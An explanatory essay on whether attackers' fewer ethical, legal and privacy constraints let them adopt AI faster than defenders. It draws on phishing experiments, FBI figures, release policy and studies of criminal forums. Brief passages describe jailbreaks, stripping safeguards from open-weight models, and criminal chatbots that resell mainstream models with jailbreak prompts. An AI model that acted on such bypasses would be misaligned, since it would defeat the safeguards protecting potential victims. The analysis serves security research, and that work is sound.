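# Attackers with fewer ethical and privacy constraints, and how fast AI capabilities reach them

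## What does it mean that attackers have fewer constraints on using AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write text, imitate voices and find flaws in software are dual-use, meaning that they help both people who protect others and people who harm them. A bank can use a model to spot fraudulent payments, and a fraudster can use a similar model to write scam messages to the bank's customers. A common view in computer security is that the fraudster starts using AI first, because the bank has to consult its lawyers, protect its customers' data and check that the tool works, while the fraudster can try it right away.

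A threat actor, or attacker for short, is a person, group or state agency that attacks, defrauds or abuses others. A defender is anyone who protects systems or people, from the volunteer who maintains a piece of free software to a bank or a national agency. The fewer-constraints argument about the two runs as follows:

1. Attackers skip checks that defenders have to go through before they use a new AI tool.
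2. Attackers therefore adopt the tool sooner.
3. New capabilities therefore do harm before defences are ready.
4. Developers should therefore allow for the attackers' head start when they decide whether, when and to whom to release a model.

The claims before the advice to developers are factual, and each may be true of one kind of crime and false of another. The advice also assumes that a developer's decision affects how soon attackers get the capability, which the other claims do not establish.

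### Capability, access, adoption and harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to damage into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its example is a criminal who automates spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient. Someone builds a capable model, and it spreads to various users. The criminal uses it to write messages to a company's staff. One message gives the criminal access to the company's files, and the criminal sells their contents to a foreign state. The path can stop at any stage. The fewer-constraints argument tends to treat several of these stages as one. AI-written scam messages show why it helps to distinguish whether the capability exists, whether an attacker has access to it, whether the attacker has adopted it, and whether harm has risen.

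Attackers can use language models to research people and write phishing emails tailored to them. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent test emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university. For the personalised messages, their software searched the web for each person's email address, then used language models to condense the results into a profile and write an email to fit it. About 10% of recipients clicked the link, compared with roughly 4% for generic messages, and each personalised email cost about three cents. A senior researcher who wrote to 100 people by hand got 24.2% to click, but needed nearly twelve hours. The university let all the emails past its spam filter, so these rates measure how persuasive the text was, not how many such emails would normally reach an inbox.

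Access means that an attacker can run the model. Czybik and colleagues assumed a scammer who avoids services like ChatGPT for secrecy, so the researchers generated the personalised emails with freely downloadable models on their own machines. But a free download is not always enough. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that is available from one that people have the hardware, skills and documentation to use. In early 2025, running the downloadable Chinese model DeepSeek v3 on one's own premises took eight graphics processors costing about $256,000 in total. Small models derived from the related model R1 ran on a personal computer. An attacker can also rent computing power, so the purchase price overstates the barrier.

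Adoption is regular use in real operations, not just having access or running a few experiments. Diffusion is the wider process by which a capability spreads from those who first have it to others, including attackers. The lag is the time between when a capability first becomes available to developers or defenders and when attackers use it. Spammers have clearly adopted AI. Columbia University's engineering school reported that AI now powers more than half of spam emails, based on a study with the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks. But according to the study's lead author, attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors and have not changed their strategies. This is a much more limited use than looking up every victim on the web, so a claim that attackers "have adopted AI" means little without a description of what they use it for.

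A rise in harm is the hardest of the four to establish. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 298,878 complaints about phishing and spoofing for 2023, 193,407 for 2024 and 191,561 for 2025. The count fell by more than a third while AI-written spam was spreading. But total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, to $20.877 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), and the FBI's figure for investment fraud losses nearly doubled in two years, from $4.57 billion to $8.65 billion.

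The FBI counted 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That is about 4% of all reported losses. The figure is probably too low, since victims often cannot tell whether a model wrote the message that fooled them. It is also the first such figure in the series, so it cannot show a trend. Complaints are a poor measure of attempts too, because most people who delete a scam email never report it.

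### Which constraints, and on whom

"Constraints" covers several things. Personal ethics is an individual's reluctance to deceive or hurt people. Group norms are what colleagues, a profession or a community will tolerate. Privacy and data law limits what data anyone may collect about other people and how they may use it. Liability is the prospect of paying for damage a tool causes. Reliability requirements are the tests a tool has to pass before an organisation uses it for anything that must not fail.

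The phishing experiment illustrates several of these, because Czybik and colleagues did roughly what a scammer does, but lawfully. They worked with the data protection offices of two institutions and with the university's security office, inside a training programme that the administration and the staff committee had approved. They had to warn employees that a phishing exercise was coming, even though the warning biased the result. They read every email before it went out and removed four. They analysed the clicks only in aggregate, to protect the participants' privacy. A scammer would do none of this, but skipping a check gives a head start only if the check was what caused the delay. For example, a criminal who needs two months to find someone to launder the money doesn't start any sooner by saving two weeks on a privacy review.

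Defenders who want to use AI, not just study it, face similar hurdles. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper on giving defenders better access to AI, lists legal uncertainty among them, because organisations hold back for fear that a regulator will find them noncompliant. It also lists distrust of tools whose workings nobody can explain.

Some of the attackers' advantage does not come from having fewer ethical or legal constraints. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than defending a whole system. A hospital that dropped its privacy policy would still have to patch all of its computers, while an intruder would need only one that it had missed. So when a defender is slow, ethics or law may not be the cause. If the main cause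 is coordination, relaxing the rules for defenders would speed them up only a little.

Attackers also differ in their aims and in which constraints are weak. State agencies spy, sabotage and sometimes steal. The FBI describes thousands of North Korean technology workers who reportedly took remote jobs under false pretences to raise money for the country's weapons programme. Organised criminal groups run extortion as a business, often with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Fraudsters deceive large numbers of people for money, sometimes from call centres or guarded compounds. Abusers target particular individuals through stalking, harassment or fake sexual images. Solaiman and colleagues note that apps built on image generators have enabled minors to make such images, and that minors are among both the perpetrators and the victims. These groups face different constraints.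 For example, an intelligence service may have legal cover at home but strict rules about secrecy, while a teenager with an app has no legal cover and no such rules.

### How developers release models

The advice at the end of the chain concerns release, where the main division is between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and run the model themselves, and no one can recall it afterwards.

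The difference matters because developers try to prevent harmful use with safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks. The provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but users still get around many safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to defeat them. Bernardi and colleagues point out that even a small team can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the developer can't see what users do with it on a private machine.

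Between locking a model away and giving it to everyone there are several intermediate choices. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels:

- fully closed, with no access for outsiders
- gradual or staged access, which widens over time
- hosted access, where people use the model through the developer's own interface
- cloud-based or API access, where customers connect their own software to the model
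- downloadable access
- fully open

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with a related idea, structured access, in which the developer offers a capability only through a controlled interface and so can enforce its policies, monitor use and withdraw access. Developers can also treat users differently, for example by opening a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. These choices matter most for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because attackers are least likely to have a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them roughly the same capability.

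Restrictions can fail at any of these levels. Meta first gave the weights of its Llama model only to researchers who asked for them, and Bernardi and colleagues note that the weights leaked online a week later.

### Where the idea comes from

Much of the present debate goes back to a 2018 paper by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* based its forecast mostly on properties of the technology. AI systems are efficient, in that a trained system can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person. They are scalable, in that more computing power or more copies let a system do the task many more times. They also diffuse easily, because software and scientific findings are easier to obtain than hardware. Other people reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks.

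Brundage and colleagues also used spear phishing as an example. Attackers had long chosen between a few laborious messages that worked well and masses of generic ones that mostly failed. The researchers expected automation to ease that trade-off, so that more people could attack more targets. Czybik and colleagues have since measured something close to this. The automated messages they studied worked better than generic ones but less well than handmade ones, and cost almost nothing.

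Lack of scruples played a smaller part in the 2018 analysis by Brundage and colleagues. They suggested that AI could weaken attackers' ethical restraint by distancing them from the people they hurt, but did not claim that attackers would generally be quicker to adopt AI. At the time, defenders already used AI widely to catch spam and malicious software, while Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that relied on it. In a survey of attendees at Black Hat, a large security conference, 62% expected such attacks within twelve months. Brundage and colleagues also warned that the absence of documented cases was weak evidence that no such attacks had happened, since an investigator who finds a phishing email can rarely tell whether a machine or a person wrote it.

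The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey for which more than 30 countries and international organisations provided expert advisers, makes the claim about constraints more explicitly. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because no standard methods exist for assuring their quality, while attackers "face no such constraints". This claim is about reliability in sectors such as power or health care, so it is narrower than the popular claim that attackers have fewer ethical and privacy constraints than defenders in general. Bengio and colleagues also found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations, but were uncertain whether AI had made attacks more numerous or more severe overall.

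### Where the chain can break

Skipping checks may not lead attackers to adopt AI early, because they may have quality standards of their own. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) considers the objection that break-ins demand stealth and discipline, so attackers may avoid tools that are expensive or unpredictable. It rejects this objection because early phishing kits were also unreliable but still made money at scale, and because automating even part of an attack changes its cost. That seems right for scam messages, where a bad email costs the sender almost nothing. It is less convincing for an intruder inside a guarded network, where one clumsy command can expose the whole operation.

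Early adoption may also fail to produce more harm. A spammer who switches from broken English to good English will probably gain some extra victims, but still has to get past filters and bank controls. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises the opposite worry about companies with poor security. Many of them have escaped notice because capable attackers were few and an attack could have serious real-world consequences. The paper forecasts that AI could end this by letting less skilled people attack more companies. It also observes that companies invested in security quickly once obscurity no longer protected them, which suggests that the damage might come in a burst and then ease.

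Finally, the case for releasing or withholding a model depends on which substitutes attackers can get. Suppose a developer withholds a model that writes excellent scam messages, but a free download writes them nearly as well. Scammers lose little, and a bank that wanted the better model to train its fraud filters may lose more. If nothing comparable exists, withholding the model could give defenders months to prepare. The relevant measure is the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing substitutes already allow. A developer can misjudge it badly by considering only how dangerous the model is on its own.

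## Which rules and risks slow defenders but not attackers?

Suppose a hospital's security team wants an AI agent, a model that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, to watch the network and cut off any computer that looks infected. Someone has to test the agent and find the money for it, a lawyer has to check which staff and patient data it reads, and a manager has to take the blame if it cuts off the wrong machine. A criminal who wants an agent to break into the hospital needs nobody's agreement. Rules cause only part of the hospital's delay. It would want some of these checks even if no law required them, because its own wards would suffer from a mistake.

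### Testing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) attributes part of defenders' delay to the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI tools. Most of the sources it cites are about related subjects. One is a summary of the replies to the US Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Base Adoption of Artificial Intelligence for Defense Applications* (2024), a request for comments on how military suppliers take up AI. Others are a European Defence Agency white paper on trustworthy military AI, a journal article on AI risk and regulation, and a piece on AI liability from the legal site Lawfare. Only *Asymmetry by Design* is mainly about AI for computer security. These sources make the claim plausible for organisations with strict reliability requirements, but they give little idea of how long a bank's or a hospital's security team waits.

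Attackers can skip the checks that organisations are advised to make before letting AI agents act on their systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out such checks in August 2026. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* (2026), organisations should decide how much autonomy the agent needs, limit what it can reach, confine it to a sealed-off environment, have people oversee it, work out how it might fail, and log what it does.

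Many defenders skip such checks too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% reported having a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them, one of the checks that supposedly slow defenders. Some organisations without one may still have been slow to adopt AI for other reasons.

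More recent figures are mostly about how security teams feel. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals. It found that 87% were seeing more AI-driven threats and few felt ready to stop them. Darktrace sells AI security products, so it has an interest in the result. The respondents may also feel unready because they are waiting for legal approval, a budget or a better tool, so the survey doesn't show how much rules slow them down.

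### Outages and blame

Most of a defender's work happens on systems that other people are using. In July 2024 a faulty update to software from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted banks, airlines and other businesses around the world. The outage shows how much damage a defender's mistake can do, although it involved no attacker and had nothing to do with AI.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, based a warning about AI on this kind of risk in the NCSC's September 2026 post *One does not simply defend agentically*. He began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. Martin (2026) summarises the rest of the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success when the exploit (code that takes advantage of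 a flaw) works or the malicious software contacts its operator. Automated tools are good at such problems because they can keep trying until the signal comes. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet network may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked, or that the intruder is hiding well.

Failure can also hurt defenders more than attackers. A failed attack may simply achieve nothing, but a bad patch can take down the connection that staff use to work from home, and a bad firewall rule can stop a business function, the kind of disruption defenders are trying to prevent. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, so defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers do. Chismon therefore thought AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while automated defences caught up.

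Chismon's warning is about the short term. The NCSC is itself building Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, and he treats safe autonomous defence as an unsolved research problem. His argument depends very little on ethics or privacy law, because it would apply even to a company with no scruples that wanted to keep its own computers running.

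### How reliable a tool has to be

A small calculation shows how far the cost of errors alone can separate the two sides. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a tool works with probability *p*, brings a gain *G* when it works and a loss *L* when it fails, and costs *c* each time. It is worth using if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

and solving for *p* gives the reliability at which someone should start using it:

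*p* > (*L* + *c*) / (*G* + *L*)

Let the gain be 100 and the cost of use 2 for everybody, so that only the loss from an error differs.

| User | Loss from an error (*L*) | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker who can simply try again | 1 | about 3% |
| Attacker whom a failure exposes | 50 | about 35% |
| Defender whose errors cause outages | 900 | about 90% |

The first attacker adopts a tool that fails 97 times in 100. The defender waits until it fails less than one time in ten, even though the calculation includes no legal, privacy or ethical constraints on either of them. The attacker in the middle row, who fears exposure, needs a more reliable tool than the first attacker but still starts well before the defender.

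Cutting paperwork does little for this defender. If compliance work raised the cost of each use from 2 to 20, the threshold would rise only from about 90% to 92%. (A rule that forbids the team to start for six months is different, because the delay is the same however good the tool is.) Reducing the damage from errors helps far more. If the team can undo a wrong action quickly, so that the damage from a mistake is 100 instead of 900, the threshold falls to 51%. Consistent with this, Chismon suggests that organisations begin with low-risk jobs, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts. The NCSC's framework for judging automation covers an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, most of which affect how much harm a mistake does.

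Human review can also lower the threshold. Suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten errors before they do damage, which cuts the average loss from an error to 90, but the reviewer's time raises the cost of each use to 12. The defender can then use a tool that is right only 54% of the time. However, the defender's agent has to wait for the reviewer, a delay that an attacker's agent doesn't face.

Faster progress in tools would also shorten the attackers' head start, even if nobody changed any rules. If a tool's reliability rose by 20 percentage points a year, it would take more than four years to get from the first attacker's threshold to the defender's. At 60 points a year, it would take less than a year and a half. Some defenders would still have to wait for a very reliable tool. An operator whose worst mistakes cost 9,900, perhaps because they stop a power station, needs one that is right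 99% of the time.

A defender also has to find out how reliable the tool is. To be 95% confident that it succeeds more than 90% of the time, a team needs 29 trials without a failure, because a tool with a 90% success rate would pass all 29 a little less than 5% of the time. Showing that it succeeds more than 99% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. A careless attacker can learn by using the tool on real targets instead. Defenders need to avoid harmful errors, so they have to test even where no regulator requires it, which is one reason their testing takes so long.

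Attackers' low threshold is partly due to a lack of scruples. An extortionist who means to lock a hospital's files and accidentally crashes its medical equipment has done enormous harm, but counts little of it as a loss. A person with a conscience would count that harm, and so would have a much larger *L*. Defenders' high threshold is mostly due to self-interest, because the systems that go down are their own.

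### Budgets, approvals and poor management

Many of the obstacles Chismon had in mind are ordinary office business. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, passes on some of his examples: getting the money to replace an old server, persuading whoever runs the systems to allow time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. Security is one of a company's many expenses, while the attack is the attacker's whole job. A company with a better AI model still has to approve the spending on security.

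Security vendors make a similar complaint about change management, the formal approval that companies require before anyone alters a live system. In *AI arms race continues, with attackers and defenders vying for position*, Higgins quotes Cristian Rodriguez of CrowdStrike, who points out that attackers have no such controls and don't care whether the defender is on holiday. But CrowdStrike's own 2024 outage is a good argument for checking changes before they go live.

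*Asymmetry by Design* has the most detailed list of what stops defenders from adopting AI, and most of it is not law. Its analysis covers two groups separately. Large software makers, security companies and government security agencies face these barriers:

- unclear law and policy
- distrust of AI tools, and regulation that follows from the distrust
- too little secure infrastructure for giving outsiders access to powerful models
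- older systems that new tools do not fit
- shortages of skills, procedures and ways to measure performance
- reluctance to share information with competitors

Energy companies face different barriers. They must comply with cybersecurity regulations, but they also have control equipment designed decades ago, networks deliberately kept apart from the internet, and few staff who know about AI. Three of these ten barriers concern law or regulation, so even if a government repealed every relevant rule, others, such as the old control equipment, would remain.

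Some critics think even this is too kind to defenders. Richard Bird of Singulr AI told Higgins that firms are using AI to cut jobs while criminals use it to do more damage, and called this "a poor leadership problem". Murphy and Stone, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government survey that supports him. It found that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Privacy law is unlikely to explain the lack of training. In November 2026 the NCSC also blamed underinvestment, warning in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed.

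Murphy and Stone suggest that this neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. A company that does not expect an attack sees little reason to pay for defence, and it seldom has to compensate customers for all the harm a leak does to them. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly that he was growing sympathetic to the view that companies will not invest, but that by and large they try to behave rationally.

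The threshold calculation gives the same result. If a company thinks an attack is unlikely, it expects to gain little from a defensive tool, say 20 instead of 100. With outages still costing 900, it would want the tool to be right 98% of the time, and it would probably not bother with one. From the outside, this company looks like one that regulation has kept from adopting the tool. Exempting it from the rules would change almost nothing, but a successful attack on a competitor might change its estimate of the risk and lead it to adopt the tool.

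### Unclear law

A clear rule can slow defenders less than a vague one. A security team that knows it must record each automated decision can build logging into the tool. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that a team unsure whether the tool is legal may wait for someone else to find out.

Energy companies face rules that are clear but burdensome. American operators of the main power grid have to file extensive documents under mandatory security standards, and an international standard for industrial systems requires strict assessments before they add AI. The assessments may be worth the delay for equipment that supplies electricity, because a mistake there would do more harm than almost any office outage.

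Some people in the security industry want a safe harbour, which is legal protection for organisations that follow an agreed standard. In *5 Steps to Build Safe Harbor for AI-Driven Cyber Defense*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, proposes that industry bodies write such a standard and that regulators let security teams test defensive AI under supervision before settling the rules. He also wants to extend an existing American law that shields companies from some liability. These measures could protect organisations from fines and lawsuits after an error, but not from the outage itself. They would therefore help most with tools whose main risk is legal, such as those that read personal data without changing anything on the network.

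### Privacy law and threat data

Privacy law best fits the popular version of the argument that attackers face fewer constraints. To detect the use of a stolen password, a defender's software may compare each login with where, when and on what device the employee usually logs in. These records are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If the company has offices on different continents, its analysts may also have to check whether they can lawfully send the records between them. By contrast, a criminal who buys stolen customer records can give all of them to a model and ask for a convincing message to each customer.

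Such data are probably valuable to scammers. In the phishing experiment by Czybik and colleagues, personalised emails worked better than generic ones, even though the software used only what it could find on the open web. A message that mentions a real hotel booking or a recent bank transfer might work even better. But a bank that wants to warn other banks about such a scam has to consider whether its warning contains personal data about the victims or the innocent owner of a hijacked account.

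Lee has seen incident teams take analysts off live investigations to check data-transfer agreements, and companies delay sharing threat information because they could not tell whether the GDPR allowed it. Recital 49, in the GDPR's preamble, does recognise network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, within limits. But the preamble guides how people read the law and is not itself an operative rule, so Lee wants lawmakers to move the recital into the main text. If he is right, much of the delay comes from lawyers' caution about what the GDPR permits rather than from anything it prohibits.

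The GDPR, a European privacy law that took effect in 2018, reduced investigators' access to information about who owns a website. Previously, an investigator who found one fraudulent site could look up its owner's name or email address in WHOIS, a directory of who has registered each domain name, and search for other sites under the same details. After the law took effect, most of these personal details were no longer public, and investigators often had to request them. According to Lee, investigations that relied on domain records went from taking hours to weeks.

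Lee gives no data for this, neither case counts nor before-and-after times. A delay is plausible, since a request takes longer than a lookup, but the size of the effect rests on one advocate's statement. The delay also affects human investigators as much as AI. A model that can group fraudulent websites in seconds does not help much while the registrar is still considering the request. Attackers benefit because the redaction hides some of their registrations and they still have their own ways of finding people.

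But relaxing privacy law to speed up defence could also help attackers, because limits on how much data companies collect and how long they keep it leave less for an intruder to steal. Lee wants only narrow exceptions that outsiders can audit, not weaker privacy law in general. Such exceptions look most useful for sharing technical details of an attack, where the personal data is incidental. They are harder to justify for keeping complete records of everyone's behaviour in case a model later finds something in them.

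### What defenders have that attackers lack

Defenders also start with some things that attackers have to steal or guess. A software company has its own source code, a record of past faults, and permission to test as often as it likes. A network's owner has logs of its normal activity, so an odd connection at night stands out. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* proposes using this inside knowledge by having defensive agents work from a map of how all the parts of a company's code fit together. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK AI Security Institute, working with the NCSC, lists hardening systems and improving threat detection among the uses of frontier AI. Some developers also give vetted defenders early access to capable models.

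Google has already used the first of these advantages. Murphy and Stone describe how it used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that human reviewers had missed, early enough for it to be fixed before release. Users had nothing to patch, and the search put none of their systems at risk. In terms of the earlier calculation, a false alarm at this stage takes up some of a programmer's time, so even a fairly unreliable tool is worth running.

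A more general argument favours defenders who invest heavily. As Murphy and Stone summarise it, Garfinkel and Dafoe showed in 2019 that extra investment by both sides tends to favour attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search only a little, they will probably find different flaws, so the attacker can use flaws the defender hasn't fixed. But a program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches thoroughly enough may find and fix them all. Real programs keep changing, and even a repair can add a new flaw, so the defender never quite finishes. The argument therefore applies much better to Google than to a company that installs updates late.

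Intruders also have to do more than find a flaw. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that an attack usually takes several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice. To use invented numbers again, suppose an attack has six steps and the defender has a 20% chance of detecting each one. The attacker would then get through unnoticed only about 26% of the time. If AI raised the chance of detection to 30% per step, that would fall to about 12%.

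Events since Chismon's post give his warning some support. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. By late November, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency found that the attackers' tools were cheap, fast and exhaustive, but noisy and so easy to detect. The tools exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

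So the victims mostly needed to replace a forgotten access key or protect an exposed connection, rather than use an AI agent that their rules prohibited. AI had shortened the time they had to make these repairs, in some cases from years to minutes. Change approvals and tight budgets can delay the repairs, but they can also be late because a manager never asked for them.

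## What slows criminals down when ethics and law do not?

Criminals don't need a privacy officer's approval to use AI. If having fewer constraints speeds adoption, they should have started using AI in their work soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and before most companies did. One way to check is to read the underground forums where many of them trade tools and advice. Some of these forums are on the ordinary web, and others are on the dark web, which people reach through anonymity software such as Tor.

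For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (programming by telling a model in plain language what to build). They found 97,895 relevant threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread over topics identified by software, and 2,603 that a language model picked out as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. They later extended the search to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read a further sample of 575.

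Relying on the language model alone would have misled the researchers. About a fifth of the threads it picked had nothing to do with the subject, and the rest gave the impression that forum members who used AI mostly used it for coding. The random threads showed that other uses were far more common.

### Much interest, little new hacking

Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two scenarios. In the first, AI agents let one person run an operation that now takes a gang. In the second, which they called vibercrime, coding assistants save criminals some time and let more beginners in, but the business of crime stays much the same. Even the second scenario overstated the change up to the end of 2025, because beginners had gained little.

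Hughes and colleagues found no credible account on the forums of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability or to make malicious software meaningfully better. Members speculated about the future of hacking, begged for free access to criminal chatbots and shared news stories about AI crime. When they praised AI for coding, they were mostly talking about their day jobs or hobby projects.

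Criminals did adopt AI for schemes that already depended on volume. Forum members used it to fill websites with text that would attract advertising money, to run fake social media accounts, and to keep up conversations in romance scams, where a fraudster fakes affection to get money. They had automated their work for years before ChatGPT, and a text generator fitted into their existing methods.

In January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using ordinary coding assistants, especially Anthropic's Claude. They mostly used them to write the everyday software that an illegal business needs, not the parts specific to hacking. People who could already program got useful results, but newcomers complained that they did not. Legitimate software companies took up the same tools at about the same time, so the criminals' freedom from ethical and legal constraints gave them no head start.

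In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the researchers told industry "don't panic yet". They were more worried about companies installing badly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little skill.

### Scripts that already work

Very little cybercrime requires original programming. Since the 2000s it has become a service industry. Some people rent out networks of infected computers, others sell access to companies they have broken into, and beginners buy or copy ready-made scripts. A beginner with a script that works has little reason to ask a model for a new one, especially if they can't tell whether the new one is any good. Hughes and colleagues found that ready-made scripts still dominated the market for software made specifically for crime.

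Ransomware groups seem to behave similarly. In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, Lyne and MacColl argue that these groups keep using what works and innovate only when their profits fall. They also doubt that the groups are short of victims. When the group Cl0p exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, it stole data relating to more than a thousand victims at once, then apparently struggled to deal with so many. Using AI to find more victims would have added to the backlog.

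Criminals have less reason to try AI while their old methods still make money. If companies patched their software faster and refused to pay ransoms, gangs would have more reason to experiment. Better defence could speed up their adoption of AI, although they would be adopting it from a weaker position.

### The cost of checking the output

Code from a model can look right and still fail, and someone has to notice the failure. Forum members told beginners that without some programming knowledge they would not know which part had broken or how to ask the model to fix it. When one member posted instructions for using a model to hide malware from antivirus programs, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, threat analysts could go home after an hour's work.

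Some criminals also test a tool before they use it. Late in 2025, one member was reluctant to deploy an AI-assisted method without knowing how often it worked. Another thought that vibe-coded software might run quickly but would be "a ticking time bomb for future headaches", because its owner would not understand it well enough to maintain it. Such complaints became much more common after January 2026. In terms of the error-cost threshold described earlier, a spammer can tolerate a tool that mostly fails, but someone who rents out an attack service has customers who expect it to still work next month.

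The need to check a model's answers helps explain why skilled people gained more than novices. A programmer who used to search the web for an error message now asks a model, and can quickly see whether the answer makes sense. But of the things that slow criminals down, this need looks the most likely to weaken as models improve. If the code usually works the first time, the ability to check it matters less, and beginners may gain the most.

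### No investors, little training and few honest sellers

A company that wants to adopt AI can borrow money, hire consultants, train its staff and sue a supplier whose product does not work. Criminals have far fewer of these options. Hughes and colleagues compare cybercrime groups to small technology start-ups that have no outside investors, poor sources of information and competitors who may rob them. Criminals rarely invent new hacking techniques and mostly adapt ones developed by academics, security companies and governments. The University of Strathclyde, where Thomas works, summed up the problem as a lack of specialist skills, time or resources to turn AI tools into new criminal capabilities.

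Most training takes place on the forums. Newcomers go there for company and belonging as well as knowledge, so a chatbot that explains hacking provides only part of what they want. Hughes and colleagues expected to find people working out good prompts together, as hobbyists do with image generators, but found very little of this apart from prompts for getting around safeguards.

The lack of honest sellers is clearest in the market for "dark" chatbots, which their makers advertise to criminals as AI without safeguards. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) covers 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025, including forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The threads mentioned 27 criminal AI products, 21 of them only once or twice. WormGPT, the best known, came up in 13 threads.

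Many of the products resold access to a mainstream model with a jailbreak prompt added, rather than building a new one, as Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* explained. In 2024, people who said they had built one such chatbot complained on a forum that the press was exaggerating its capabilities, and described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Hughes and colleagues saw many requests for free access to these products but almost no reports of anyone succeeding with them. Discussion of the products has declined since early 2024.

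According to the security company ReliaQuest, sellers trade in access instead of building something better for economic reasons. An effective offensive tool is expensive and difficult to build, and still unreliable. Criminals also have to pay for computing and deal with models' made-up answers, like everyone else.

Buyers also had reason to fear the seller. One forum member warned that the maker of an automated scam-calling tool could build in a back door and collect the passwords his customers tricked victims into revealing. A fraudster cheated this way can hardly go to court. Contract law helps slow a bank down when it buys an AI product, but it also lets the bank trust the seller. Dupont and colleagues suggest that police could increase criminals' mistrust by discrediting established sellers and flooding the forums with fake products.

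Some criminals thought they had fallen behind. In January 2025 a member of XSS, one of the more exclusive forums, wrote that attackers had always been a step ahead of defenders but were now a little behind, because CrowdStrike already used AI to analyse threats. In March, members of another exclusive forum, Exploit.in, asked its administrators for a section on AI. "We are lagging behind, comrades," one of them wrote. The administrators created the section.

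### Crowded markets

If a tool makes a scheme cheaper for everyone who runs it, they may soon earn no more than before. Suppose a spammer has 100 websites that each earn $2 a week from advertising, or $200 in total. With AI, the spammer can run 1,000. If rivals do the same and earnings fall to 20 cents per site, the spammer again earns $200 a week but has ten times as many sites to maintain.

The numbers are invented, but forum members described something similar. From 2024, people who ran advertising websites complained of falling income, partly because Google had begun to put AI summaries above its search results and users were asking chatbots instead of searching. They responded by using AI to produce even more pages, but they had to edit the text by hand because search engines might rank obvious machine writing lower. Other small schemes, such as selling AI-written e-books, often brought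 in only a few hundred dollars a week.

Some romance scammers believed they had fewer potential victims because lonely people were turning to chatbots for affection, and that those who remained had grown suspicious of automated messages. One member who sold sexual conversations online, a business that overlaps with romance fraud, was advised to emphasise that a real woman was replying and to charge more for it.

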